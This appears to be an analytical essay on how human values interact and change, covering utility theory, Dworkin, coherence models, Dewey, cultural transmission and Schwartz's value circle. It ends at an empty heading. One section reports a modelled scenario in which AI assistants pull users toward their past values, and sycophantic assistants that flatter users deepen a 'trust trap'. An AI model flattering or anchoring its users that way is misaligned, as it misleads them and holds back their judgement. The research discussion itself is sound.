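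A sum can sometimes rank the options correctly even when the utility function has an interaction term. Halving each utility in the friendship example and adding 1 gives 1 for neither value, 2 for friendship, 2.5 for leisure and 5 for both. Since 5 is 2 × 2.5, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that ranks the four outcomes correctly. The sum fails only for lotteries. On the original scale, an even chance of both or neither has an expected utility of 4, so the person prefers it to an even chance of friendship alone or leisure alone, which has an expected utility of 2.5. If her utilities were additive, she would be indifferent between the two lotteries.

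Mild interactions of this kind may not stay mild at extreme levels. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications*, which studies additive, multiplicative and more general forms, proves that if utility has no upper or lower limit, then either the additive form holds or preferences over some value reverse somewhere. In the multiplicative form, the worth of leisure is multiplied by 1 + k·u(friendship). If k is positive and friendships can become bad enough, this factor becomes negative and preferences over leisure reverse.

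The practical objection to interactions is that a person would have to answer too many questions. For ten yes-or-no values, a weighted sum needs 10 weights. Letting every pair interact adds 45 coefficients, for a total of 55. Letting every combination have its own effect brings the total to as many as 1,023, apart from a constant. At one question a minute, estimating all 1,023 takes about 17 hours, compared with ten minutes for the weighted sum. Generalised additive models reduce the number of questions by adding functions of small, overlapping groups of values, such as f(honesty, success) + g(success, leisure). If only four of the 45 pairs interact, 14 coefficients are enough.

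So interdependence rules out representing values as a weighted sum, but not as a utility function. The table for honesty and success is a utility function, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions don't require values to be separable. Even Dancy's holism is compatible with a utility function if the number of considerations is finite. Selim Berker argues that Dancy's rejection of principles requires more than holism, because it requires that no finite rule leads from the reasons in a case to a verdict. He argues that it then becomes unclear what "counting in favour" means. Ten yes-or-no considerations produce 1,024 possible cases, and a list of the verdict in each case would be a finite rule. Dancy's position therefore requires an unlimited number of considerations that might matter.

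### Dworkin's simultaneous equations

In the colleague's case, we know what honesty and success are before we ask how they combine. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that political values depend on one another more deeply. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he argued that we can't work out what liberty is without also working out what equality is, and compared the task to solving simultaneous equations. He defined liberty as the freedom to do as one likes while respecting other people's moral rights. On this definition, if everyone has a right to basic healthcare, a fair tax to pay for it takes away no liberty. If liberty meant doing whatever one likes, every tax would reduce it, and a state that taxed the rich to pay for healthcare would be sacrificing liberty to equality.

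Ronald Dworkin concluded that genuine values never conflict. Winter (2015), in *Justice for Hedgehogs, Conceptual Authenticity for Foxes*, classes him as an unusual pluralist, since he accepts many distinct values, and challenges his conclusion with a test case. An epidemic strikes a country that is equal by Dworkin's standards. The only people with the talent to treat the disease have severe seasonal depression and won't work in winter for any salary. The state must either force them to work or leave people who fall ill in winter untreated. Winter argues that forcing them to work violates liberty, that leaving the sick untreated violates equality, and that no plausible redefinition of either value removes the conflict.

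Dworkin could redefine equality as equal treatment so far as other people's rights allow. Winter objects that this is circular, because liberty would depend on the rights that equality creates, and equality on the rights that liberty creates. Circularity isn't a problem by itself, since values that depend on each other can still have a single solution. In the equations x + y = 10 and x − y = 2, for example, x must be 6 and y must be 4. But Winter's case has two solutions. Either the sick have a right to treatment in winter and the doctors' liberty doesn't include refusing, or the doctors have a right to refuse and equality doesn't include that treatment. Both pairs of definitions are consistent, so we can't use consistency to choose between them.

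Winter also thinks redefinition removes part of what people cared about, a loss he calls "value erosion". He borrows Robert Nozick's example of the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who grows rich because fans pay to watch him. If the police jailed Chamberlain for playing illegal games for money, Dworkin would have to say that Chamberlain had lost no liberty, because the law was just. Dworkin accepts this because he sees no loss in preventing people from doing what they have no right to do, such as murder. Winter replies that a justified use of force is still force, and that people may value having choices whatever the choices are.

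Winter's position is more natural for a prisoner's freedom, and it doesn't require treating values as separable. The worth of Chamberlain's freedom to earn could depend on how poor other people are, even if "freedom" keeps its ordinary meaning. An interaction term can represent that dependence without defining the conflict away.

### Priorities as outputs

Someone has to supply the weights in all these formulas. Millgram and Thagard (1996), in *Deliberative coherence*, treat priorities partly as a result of deciding. They argue that choosing well is often choosing the most coherent plan, and they wrote a computer program to find it.

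Their program represents goals and actions as nodes in a network. A positive link joins an action to a goal it helps achieve, or one goal to another that it helps. A negative link joins two nodes that are hard to combine. Goals that matter for their own sake are also linked to a special node that is always active, and the strength of this link represents their initial priority. Every node except the special one starts at zero. The program repeatedly adjusts each of these nodes according to the nodes linked to it, until the numbers stop changing. It accepts the nodes that end above zero and rejects the rest.

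One of Millgram and Thagard's examples is a professor with a job offer from another university. He values scientific understanding, his family's happiness and his own happiness for their own sake. Moving would bring prestige, salary, excitement and better colleagues, while staying would be more comfortable. The network settles on moving, and his own comfort gets a low priority because it conflicts with excitement. When they make his and his family's comfort matter for its own sake, the network settles on staying.

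Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt's simpler method, in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, shows how a priority can change. It defines coherence through positive and negative constraints. Two goals satisfy a positive constraint if we accept both or reject both, and a negative constraint if we accept only one. The most coherent choice satisfies the constraints with the greatest total weight.

Suppose an academic gives research an initial priority of 0.5 and teaching 0.3, and accepting each goal adds its priority to a total. The two goals compete for her time, so they have a negative constraint of 0.4 between them. Then she thinks of writing a textbook based on her course. The book has a positive constraint of 0.3 with each goal. For each choice about research and teaching, the table shows the higher of two totals, one with the book accepted and one with it rejected.

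| Goals she accepts | Before the book | After the book |
|---|---|---|
| Research only | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Teaching only | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.6 |

Before she thinks of the book, the most coherent choice is to give up teaching as a goal. Once she has thought of it, the most coherent choice is to keep both goals and write the book. Her initial priority for teaching is 0.3 in both cases, but whether she pursues it depends on what else she could pursue.

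This is closer to a utility function than it looks. The total is a function with pairwise interactions, and for ten goals it can require 10 priorities and 45 constraints, the same 55 numbers as before. But it ranks sets of commitments instead of outcomes. The total also becomes hard to maximise as goals multiply, because no known method is always fast, and a network may reach a good combination but miss the best one.

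### What justifies the result?

A coherent set of goals could still be a bad one. Hurka (2011), in *Ronald Dworkin, Justice for Hedgehogs*, notes that Dworkin never addresses the common objection that coherence helps to justify a set of judgements only if at least one of them is independently credible. Dworkin argues that evolutionary explanations of our moral beliefs don't undermine them, because the beliefs support one another. Hurka points out that this argument fails if some of the beliefs need independent credibility and their evolutionary origin removes it.

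Thagard and Verbeurgt's definition of coherence lets us state the objection precisely. Without initial priorities, total coherence depends only on which goals we treat alike, by accepting both or rejecting both, and which we treat differently. It therefore stays the same if we reject every goal we had accepted and accept every goal we had rejected. Any set of goals is as coherent as the set of goals it leaves out, so the academic could not use coherence alone to decide whether to choose research and the book or only teaching.

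The initial priorities break such ties, but they also need to be justified. Thagard's earlier program for judging scientific theories gives observations a similar initial priority, which scientists can defend because observations usually depend on the facts they report. Millgram and Thagard trace the priority of goals to biological needs, social comparison and even indoctrination. These origins may explain why someone has a goal without giving any reason to think it worth having. Dworkin claimed only that a responsible person must try to make her convictions cohere, and accepted that two people could do so perfectly and still disagree.

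The links are easier to criticise, because many depend on facts. If the professor found that people at more prestigious universities are no happier than his present colleagues, he should weaken the link between prestige and happiness, and the network might settle on staying. But if a cult has taught a man to put obedience first, he may have no false links, and his goals may fit together better than those of a parent torn between work and family. Anyone who thinks he is making a mistake has to argue that obedience doesn't deserve the priority he gives it.

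## Values that evolve with experience, institutions and technology

Millgram and Thagard's program needs initial priorities before it can work out which plan is most coherent. The American philosopher John Dewey thought that people revise even their priorities by acting on them and seeing what happens. In his view, a person's values and surroundings shape each other. Economists have since modeled how this could happen across a whole society.

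### Goals that change along the way

Dewey called a goal an "end-in-view", a foreseen result that guides what someone does now. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he argued that people form goals from activities they are already doing. They threw and shot things before there were targets, liked some of the results, and then set up targets to make shooting more interesting. Reaching a goal also raises new questions, as a sailor who reaches port has to decide what to do there.

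The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a walker heading for a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She finds a log long enough to cross it, but the log is narrow at one end and she has poor balance. Once she pictures herself falling, the lake seems less attractive. Dewey concluded that it is irrational to fix a goal before finding out what reaching it will involve and what else it will lead to.

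A defender of fixed preferences can accept this example. The walker may have learned only that the log was narrow. She may always have ranked an afternoon at the lake above going home, and going home above a broken leg.

Dewey's example of a man buying a suit is harder to explain this way. The man usually cares more about price and durability than about style, but he needs this suit for interviews for a much better-paid job. Dewey argued that the man's usual weights can't settle the choice because he formed them for different purchases, so he has to decide how much style should count this time. That depends partly on information, such as what employers notice. But the man also expects to care more about style once he has the job, which is a change in what he wants.

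Dewey treated value judgements as hypotheses that people test by acting on them and seeing whether they value the results. Critics object that this evaluates only means, and that without some ultimate end the evaluation would never stop. Dewey answered that at any moment people hold some things dear without questioning them, though they can question them later. His answer explains how people can stop evaluating and reach a decision, but it doesn't show that the things they held dear were good.

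Another weakness of the test is that acting on a judgement can change the person who evaluates the results. Suppose the man gets the job and is glad a year later that he bought the stylish suit. The suit may have been a good choice, or the job may have taught him to like such suits.

### What markets and jobs teach

In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles reviews evidence that institutions change people's preferences, by which he means any lasting reasons for behaviour, including values and habits. He argues that markets, firms and families influence these reasons because they determine whom people meet, what tasks they do and what they get rewarded for. They also affect whom children and newcomers copy.

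People can behave differently under a new institution without having new preferences. In one experiment that Bowles describes, people decided how to divide $10 with a partner. They offered significantly less when they had earned the role of divider in a quiz and the experimenters called the division an "exchange". Bowles thinks the market setting brought out selfish behaviour they were already capable of, rather than making them more selfish. Dietrich and List would similarly say that different properties had become salient. Bowles counts new behaviour as a change in preferences only if it carries over to situations outside the institution that produced it.

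Studies of work provide some of the best evidence that experience in one part of life carries over into others. The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues surveyed male employees in the United States, Japan and Poland. Men who made more of their own decisions at work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in raising their children. Because independent-minded men might choose such jobs, Kohn's group also used data that followed people over time, and found effects in both directions, including from the job to the man. Robert Karasek studied Swedish workers between 1968 and 1974, when employers were redesigning many jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics, and the results were significant in eight of the nine groups he examined.

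The evidence on payment is more mixed. In a 1974 study, William Upton offered money to some of 1,261 potential blood donors in Kansas City and Denver. Regular donors who were offered money were substantially less likely to donate than those who were not. Among less motivated people, the offer had a small positive effect that could have been due to chance. A defender of fixed preferences can say that the regular donors already wanted to give a gift, and that payment turned the donation into something else. *Economic incentives and social preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2011) surveyed 50 experiments and found that incentives can either weaken or strengthen people's concern for others. Payments for vaccination show a similar pattern. Sethi's *Sam Bowles on Endogenous Preferences* cites a Swedish study in which modest payments raised vaccination rates and an American trial in which payments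 had negative effects on hesitant people.

Generalising from experiments to whole societies is also hard. Carpenter (2005), in *Endogenous Social Preferences*, found that people cared less about others in more anonymous settings and when they competed in a market. But in a bargaining experiment in four countries, people made higher offers in the United States and the former Yugoslavia than in Israel and Japan. Bowles notes that the first two were apparently the most and least market-like of the four. He concedes that little of his evidence would convince a determined sceptic.

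Bowles also offers a model of how a new institution could change a culture. People copy a trait partly because it pays and partly because it is common. Let p be the share of people with trait x, and let g be the extra payoff from the rival trait y. In a simple version that gives payoff and conformity equal weight, x gains ground whenever

p − 1/2 > g.

Suppose x is a commitment to working on village projects and y is a preference for working for wages. If the wage-earners' advantage is 0.3, the village commitment keeps spreading as long as more than 80% of people share it, even though it pays less. If a new mine raises the advantage to 0.6, the commitment declines even when 99% share it. Something like this may have happened in the central highlands of Peru in the early twentieth century. According to Florencia Mallon's history, which Bowles cites, villagers took jobs in distant mines and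 sent home cash instead of the labour they owed. Richer peasants came to depend less on their neighbours, and eventually the village could no longer enforce the obligation.

### Why minority values survive

Minority religions and customs would soon disappear if people simply copied the majority. Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier explain their survival by parents' efforts to pass them on. *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization* (Bisin and Verdier, 2010) reviews the models that grew out of this idea. The basic model assumes "imperfect empathy", in which parents care about their children but judge their children's lives by the parents' own values. A devout mother wants her son to be happy, but she would also rather he were devout, even if he would be just as happy otherwise.

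Suppose a share q of the population has the mother's trait. Her efforts succeed with probability d. If they fail, the child copies someone at random from the population, who has the trait with probability q. The chance that the child ends up with the trait is therefore

P = d + (1 − d)q.

Her efforts add less when more people share her faith, because her son is then more likely to pick it up anyway. Raising d by 0.1 raises P by 0.1 × (1 − q), which is 0.08 when q is 20% but only 0.02 when q is 80%. Let B be the value she places on having a child who shares her faith, and subtract d²/2 for the burden of the effort. She then does best by choosing d = (1 − q)B, so a parent in a small minority tries harder.

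Suppose 20% of people belong to the minority and B is 0.5 for every parent. Minority parents choose d = 0.4 and majority parents choose d = 0.1. A minority child keeps the trait with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52, and a majority child acquires it with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The minority's share in the next generation is 0.2 × 0.52 + 0.8 × 0.18, or 24.8%. In general, if d₁ and d₂ are the efforts of the two groups of parents, the share changes from q to

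q + q(1 − q)(d₁ − d₂).

The minority grows until parents in both groups try equally hard to pass on their trait. This happens when the minority reaches 50% of the population if both groups have the same B, and 25% if minority parents have a B of 0.2 and majority parents a B of 0.6. In both cases the two traits coexist indefinitely.

This result depends on parents making less effort to pass on their values as their group grows. If a larger community can run its own schools, its members may find it easier to pass on their values, and the larger group could then absorb the smaller one. Parents also influence some traits less than others. Bowles cites evidence that children take very few of their food preferences from their parents, although ethnic differences in food persist. In *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (2023), Bisin and Verdier discuss newer models in which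 culture and institutions affect each other. For example, a majority might pass a school law that makes it harder for minority parents to pass on their values.

### New technology and new values

The models of Bowles and of Bisin and Verdier explain how existing traits spread, but not where a new value comes from. In *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022), Ibo van de Poel and Olya Kudina use Dewey's ideas to explain how technology can produce one. They treat values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience. A new technology can create a situation in which people can no longer use those tools to decide what to do. They then have to investigate, and may adapt an old value or develop a new one.

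Privacy is an example of an existing value that people adapt to new technology. Someone who thinks of privacy as not being watched at home has to extend the idea when her phone starts recording where she goes. Sustainability is closer to a new value, because it became a common standard for judging products only after people had seen what industry was doing to the environment. A defender of fixed preferences could answer that people always cared about clean air and their grandchildren, and that they derived a preference for sustainability from those concerns when they got new information. That is plausible for some people, but less so for someone who now objects to waste even when it harms nobody.

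If a personal AI assistant keeps a record of what its user used to value, that record may also influence what she values next.

### A model of users and their assistants

Three researchers at Google DeepMind have modelled this possibility. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent values as points in a space, where each dimension stands for one value. The model keeps track of three points for each user:

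- V, the values she holds now.
- M, her assistant's model of those values.
- E, the values that would serve her best in her present social environment.

E moves in small steps or sudden jumps, for example when a population ages or a new technology arrives. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way towards V, so a high λ means the assistant updates quickly. V changes in four ways. The user explores at random, moves towards the average values of the people she knows, and moves a fraction w of the way towards E as she learns from experience. The assistant also pulls her a fraction α of the way towards M.

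Tomašev and colleagues' "alignment strength", α, measures how strongly the assistant draws the user towards its record of her, not how well it serves her.

To see what the assistant's pull does, take a single user, ignore her random exploration, and let E move at a constant speed v in one direction. After a while V and M move at the same speed as E, each some distance behind. The assistant moves by λ(V − M) at each step, and this must equal v, so

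V − M = v/λ.

The user moves by w(E − V) because of what she learns, minus α(V − M) because the assistant pulls her back. This must also equal v, so

w(E − V) = v + αv/λ,

and therefore

E − V = v(α + λ)/(λw).

Dividing by v gives her lag in steps, (1/w)(1 + α/λ). Without the assistant's influence, her lag would be 1/w. The assistant multiplies this by 1 + α/λ, so its effect depends on how strong its influence is compared with how quickly it updates.

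The table uses the model's default settings of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05. Its last column shows how long she would take, under the equations, to close half the distance to E after a single jump.

| Influence of the assistant (α) | User's lag | Assistant's lag | Time to close half the gap after a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 steps | 30 steps | 14 steps |
| 0.1 | 40 steps | 50 steps | 25 steps |
| 0.4 | 100 steps | 110 steps | 66 steps |

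The assistant is always ten steps behind the user, however much it influences the user. Tomašev and colleagues assume that people decide how much to use an assistant by how well it matches their present values. A user who is 100 steps behind her environment therefore has no more reason to distrust her assistant than one who is 40 steps behind. They call this a trust trap, and add that a sycophantic assistant, one that flatters users by agreeing with them, would make it harder to escape because users would not notice even the ten-step gap.

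A long lag can still reduce her utility only slightly, because in the model utility falls with the square of the distance to E, at least for small distances. At the default drift speed of 0.002 per step, a lag of 20 steps is a distance of 0.04, and her utility from acting on her own values is 0.997 out of 1. A lag of 100 steps lowers it to 0.923. The formula assumes that the environment keeps moving in the same direction, but in the simulations E takes steps in random directions, which partly cancel out. Without AI influence or random exploration, the typical gap would be about 0.006 instead of 0.04.

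### Slow recovery and lock-in

Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 users with 60 dimensions of value and measured how long average utility took to return to 90% of its earlier level after sudden jumps in E. Recovery took longer as the assistants' influence (α) grew, but faster updating (a higher λ) removed much of the delay. Recovery was slowest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. Faster updating also reduces the lag in the formula for steady drift. With α at 0.4, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the lag from 100 steps to 40.

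In a shorter simulation, E jumped by 1.5 units at step 30 of 150. Users whose assistants had weak influence (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, but those whose assistants had strong influence (α = 0.5) stayed far from E and kept relying on them. Tomašev and colleagues call the second group trapped and connect the result to value lock-in, in which present values become entrenched and hard to revise.

In the basic model, the mechanism delays people, perhaps for a long time, but doesn't stop them, so "trapped" is too strong. An appendix to the paper proves that the effect of any jump eventually dies away, however strong the assistant's influence is. With the default λ and w, users with α = 0.5 would still have 37% of the distance left when the simulation ended, compared with 6% for users with α = 0.1. The users with α = 0.5 would get down to 6% about 350 steps after the jump.

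Some of the paper's extensions have more serious effects. In one, users learn about the world partly through the assistant, which presents it in line with their old values. If half of what a user learns comes this way, her lag at α = 0.1 rises from 40 steps to 90. If all of it does, she stops following the environment.

In another extension, developers also pull every assistant towards a fixed set of values, C. Suppose the strength of this pull, λ and α are all 0.1. The user then settles halfway between C and E. If E keeps moving, she follows at half its speed and falls further and further behind. This is much closer to lock-in than the basic model, and the cause is the fixed target rather than the assistant's memory of the user.

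Tomašev and colleagues also let institutions respond to what people value, so that E is drawn towards the average of V. People whose values change slowly then slow down their institutions, which they call "double stagnation". If institutions respond as fast as people learn, E moves at half the speed that outside events alone would produce when α is 0, a third when α is 0.1, and a sixth when α is 0.4. Over the same range of α, the distance between people and their environment grows by only about two thirds. Since utility in the model depends only on this distance, a society that had nearly stopped changing could look fairly well off. Judging that it had lost something would require a standard outside the utility function.

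Unlike parents in Bisin and Verdier's model, nobody in this model tries harder to preserve a value because it is becoming rare, so the model may exaggerate how quickly groups become alike. If two groups would do best with values of +1 and −1, and social influence is as strong as learning, they end up at +1/3 and −1/3, even without any influence from AI.

### Testing the model

Tomašev and colleagues prove that losses always rise with α, the strength of the assistant's influence, so the best assistant has no influence. This main result follows almost directly from the premises of the basic model. The assistant can influence a user only by drawing her towards an average of her past values, which must hold her back if the best values keep changing. The model includes no way for an assistant to help someone learn.

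A real assistant might do both. It could remind a new father of his ambitions at twenty-five and explain what other parents wish they had known. In the model, the explanation would raise w, the user's rate of learning. If α and λ are equal, the assistant doubles the user's lag, so it would have to double w to compensate. If it tripled w to 0.15, the lag would be about 13 steps, compared with 20 without the assistant. Whether assistants slow people down or speed them up is therefore an empirical question.

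The AI persuasion experiments that the paper cites don't show whether an assistant's memory slows changes in its user's values either, since they mostly show AI systems moving people away from their earlier opinions. Researchers could test this better by giving some people an assistant with a long memory and others the same assistant with a memory that fades after a few weeks, then following both groups through a major change, such as moving abroad or starting a first job. The model predicts that the long-memory group's values will change more slowly, and that the difference will be largest among people whom the assistant influences most. If both groups changed at the same rate, either α would be close to zero or the assistants would be compensating for the shorter memory in some other way.

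Such a study would also show how much real time each step represents. If a step is a day, a lag of 100 steps is a little over three months, which might not matter much. If it is a month, the lag is more than eight years. The length of a step depends partly on how quickly people's values change without AI, which researchers have studied by surveying successive generations.

E would be much harder to measure. Researchers could check whether someone who moves abroad comes to share her new neighbours' values, but that would measure conformity, and her neighbours' values might not be the best ones for her or for them. Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that reduces its influence and updates faster when its user is far from E. This works well in their simulations. Reducing the influence alone works less well, because the assistant's old record pulls the user back once its influence returns.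 But an assistant would need some measure of which values are best to detect this distance. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals. Whoever chose those signals would largely decide which changes count as progress.

### Adaptation and improvement

Tomašev and colleagues use E to mean the values that bring a person the most utility under present conditions. In a police state, those might include obedience and a willingness to inform on friends. A dissident's distance from such values would count as maladaptation in the model. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this limitation and say that a strong attachment to earlier values could protect people when a society is abandoning human rights. The delay of 100 steps would then be an advantage.

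Evolution doesn't provide a better standard. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that natural selection gave animals internal substitutes for fitness, so that an animal spits out a bitter berry instead of finding out whether it is poisonous. This helps explain why creatures have values that suit their surroundings. But natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and a person can reasonably want something else, such as a life without children.

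Dewey wanted people to revise their values in light of the widest consequences for everyone, which is a more demanding standard than fitting in. Kohn's findings show why that standard is hard to apply. If closely supervised workers come to care less about making their own decisions, they may sincerely report being content with supervision. Their contentment is evidence about the job, but the job helped to produce it.

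Researchers could partly address this by asking people who have experienced both kinds of work, in both orders. If workers who moved from supervised to independent jobs prefer independence, and so do workers who moved the other way, their preference can't be just an adaptation to their current job. If each group prefers its current job, the answers show that people adapt, but not which job is better.

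## Whether people's values change, and whether they change together

Psychologists measure how much people's values change by giving the same people the same questionnaire months or years apart. Many rely on Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory, which lists ten basic values and predicts which of them conflict. If the theory also holds for change, someone who starts to care more about following rules should start to care less about making up her own mind.

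Changes in a person's values can be linked even if the values are separable. Someone who adds up a separate score for each value may still give one value less weight whenever she gives another more.

### Schwartz's value circle

Schwartz defined ten values, each by the goal behind it, and placed them around a circle. Neighbouring values share a motivation, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Nine of the ten each belong to one of four groups.

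| Group | Basic values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (independent thought), stimulation (novelty) | Conservation |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement (personal success), power (status and control) | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (the welfare of people one knows), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature) | Self-enhancement |

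The tenth value, hedonism, lies between stimulation and achievement. A refined version of the theory divides the same circle into nineteen narrower values, for example by separating conformity to rules from other kinds of conformity.

Values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle conflict because people often have to act against one to pursue the other, not because they are opposites in meaning. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of an employee whose boss asks her to do something she objects to. If she complies, she acts on conformity and security but against self-direction, and if she refuses, she does the reverse. Schwartz thought that repeatedly facing such situations leads most people to favour one side of the circle.

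Researchers test the structure by asking people to rate each value as a guiding principle in their lives, or to say how much they resemble a person who holds it. They draw a map that places two values close together if people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. Studies in more than 80 countries support the predicted circle, though rarely in its exact form. Only one of the 40 samples that Schwartz examined in 1992 matched the predicted order perfectly, but most departures were small, such as two neighbouring values swapping places.

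These maps mostly describe differences between people, and one person's values may not change in the same pattern. Skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, but a typist who speeds up usually makes more mistakes. To test the theory of change, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

### Four studies of change

In four groups, Bardi and colleagues subtracted each person's first score on a value from their second, then mapped the changes in the same way as the ratings.

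| Participants | Time between surveys | Main departures from the predicted order |
|---|---|---|
| 811 school pupils in and near Germany, average age 15 | 9 months | Two pairs of neighbours changed places |
| 129 new students at a British university | 1 year | One pair changed places; achievement fitted nowhere |
| 119 new students at the same university | 3 months | One pair changed places; stimulation moved close to tradition and conformity |
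| 135 Australian adults, average age 39 | 2 years | Hedonism was out of order; social concern moved close to security |

The maps mostly resembled the circle. A rise in one value tended to go with slight rises in its neighbours and falls in the opposite values. But the pattern was loose. The circle's two dimensions accounted for only 33% to 36% of the variation in how people changed, and two dimensions would have accounted for about 20% even if changes in the ten values had been unrelated. In the three-month study, students who came to care more about stimulation tended to care less about hedonism (r = −0.26), although the two are neighbours.

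Even if the changes formed a perfect circle, that wouldn't show that a change in one value causes changes in others. A strict new employer might teach someone to care more about both conformity and security, without either affecting the other. Experiments can separate these possibilities by changing one value and measuring the rest, as Gregory Maio and his colleagues did in a laboratory. According to Bardi and colleagues' description of the experiment, values in the same group as the targeted value moved on average in the same direction, and values in the opposite group moved the other way.

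Maio's team also found that priming people with achievement, or bringing it to mind, made them less likely to volunteer, and volunteering is an expression of benevolence. Because this result is about behaviour, it doesn't depend on how anyone scores a questionnaire. But priming may only make achievement salient for a few minutes, in Dietrich and List's sense, without changing how much people value it.

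### Do incoherent values change more?

Bardi and colleagues also suggest why changes might follow the circle. If an employee comes to care more about both conformity and self-direction, she will feel conflicted every time she is given an order she objects to. After enough of these conflicts, she may resolve them by caring less about one of the values. People whose values fit the circle badly should therefore change more than people whose values fit it well.

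In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction on 7,126 children and adolescents, mostly aged 6 to 18. They combined 13 samples from seven cultural groups in Australia, Israel, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. Each child answered two to six times, at intervals of three months to two years. They measured how badly each child's first answers fitted a map of the values. For example, the answers of a child who rated achievement very high and power very low would fit badly, because the two values are neighbours on the map.

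Children with less coherent values changed more. Of 88 correlations between incoherence and change, 80 were positive and statistically significant. The average correlations were between 0.29 and 0.40 when the researchers compared each child's values with the map for the child's own sample, and between 0.15 and 0.20 when they used Schwartz's theoretical circle. A correlation of 0.40 means incoherence accounts for 16% of the variation in how much children changed, and one of 0.15 means about 2%. The link was about equally strong at all ages.

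Careless answers could produce the same correlation. A bored child who ticks boxes at random will probably look incoherent in the first survey and seem to have changed by the second, even if her values haven't. The correlations were generally weaker when Daniel and colleagues estimated a trend over three or more surveys instead of comparing the first two, as we would expect if noise were part of the explanation. But the trends still include the first survey, so a stricter test would use incoherence in that survey to predict change between the second and third.

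The study also doesn't show that the changes made the children's values more coherent, and there is some evidence that coherence doesn't increase steadily. Daniel, Döring and Cieciuch (2022), in *Development of Intra-Individual Value Structures in Middle-Childhood*, compared 4,615 children from 12 countries and found that values fitted the circle best at ages nine and ten, and less well before and after. They found the same pattern when they followed 629 Polish children through three yearly surveys. Older children may take on new values faster than they can reconcile them. If so, incoherence is a result of change as well as a possible cause of it.

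### What centring does to the scores

Some people rate almost every value 6 or 7 out of 7, while others rarely go above 4. To correct for this, researchers usually centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating from all of her ratings. A centred score shows how important a value is to her compared with her other values. But her centred scores always add up to zero, so when some rise, others must fall.

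Suppose a woman rates self-direction, stimulation, security and conformity at 4 each. A year later, she rates the first two at 6 and still rates the other two at 4.

| Value | Raw change | Centred change |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | +2 | +1 |
| Stimulation | +2 | +1 |
| Security | 0 | −1 |
| Conformity | 0 | −1 |

The centred scores suggest that she gave up some security and conformity for openness, although her raw scores suggest that she cares about security and conformity as much as ever.

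Bardi and colleagues reply that centring forces the changes to balance but doesn't determine which values fall. This is a good reply to the claim that centring created the whole circle. If ten values changed independently and by similar amounts, centring would give every pair the same correlation, −1/9, so it could not make neighbours on the circle rise together.

However, centring can make unrelated values look opposed. In a perfectly regular circle, it lowers every covariance by the same amount, which keeps the pairs in the same order but can make some of their covariances negative. The studies therefore provide fairly good evidence that neighbouring values move together more than opposite values do, but much weaker evidence that when people come to care more about one value, they come to care less, in absolute terms, about its opposite.

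As a further precaution, Bardi and colleagues repeated the analysis using changes in the rank order of each person's values, which centring doesn't affect. They also asked the Australian adults to pick the most and least important values from sets of six, which made centring unnecessary. But both methods measure only relative importance. If one value moves up a ranking, another has to move down, so none of the four studies could have detected someone whose values had all become more important.

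Raw ratings, by contrast, can show opposing values rising together. For *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020) asked 124 British students how important various values had been to them, were now, and would be in the future. Students who rated self-transcendence and self-enhancement, which are opposites on the circle, reported that both had become more important and expected this to continue. Students who rated conservation values reported no such rise, so the pattern wasn't just a tendency to rate everything higher later in life. These are beliefs about change, and people may misremember the past or flatter their future selves, but they show that people can readily imagine both values becoming more important to them.

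Researchers could test this by collecting raw ratings from the same people several years apart. To correct for people who rate everything highly, they could also ask for ratings of unrelated things, such as foods, and subtract each person's average rating of those. Unlike ordinary centring, this would allow all ten values to rise at once.

Relative scores may be enough to predict choices. The employee given an objectionable order has to choose between conformity and self-direction, so her choice depends on which is more important to her. But we can't learn from relative scores whether caring more about one value requires caring less about another.

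### Where the circle flattens

The circle also fits some countries better than others. Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, analysed 98 national samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey. They measured how much of the variation in people's answers lay along each of two axes, one contrasting personal values with social ones, and the other contrasting "growth" values, such as self-direction and universalism, with "protection" values, such as security and power.

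The growth–protection axis accounted for 22% of the variation in Austria in 2002 but 2% in Turkey in 2008. It was also below 5% in some samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine. Its share tended to be higher in more developed countries (r = 0.76). The other axis always accounted for at least 10%. In the less developed countries, the circle was therefore closer to an ellipse, or even a line.

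If valuing growth hardly conflicts with valuing protection in a population, there is little reason to expect a rise in one to bring a fall in the other. Strack and Dobewall used a short, 21-item questionnaire, and some of the difference they found may come from how people answer surveys. In Turkey in 2008, a general tendency to agree or disagree with every item accounted for 32% of the variation. Still, Bardi and colleagues recruited their participants in Britain, Australia, Germany and Germany's neighbours, so their results may not extend to places where the two values conflict less.

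### How long changes last

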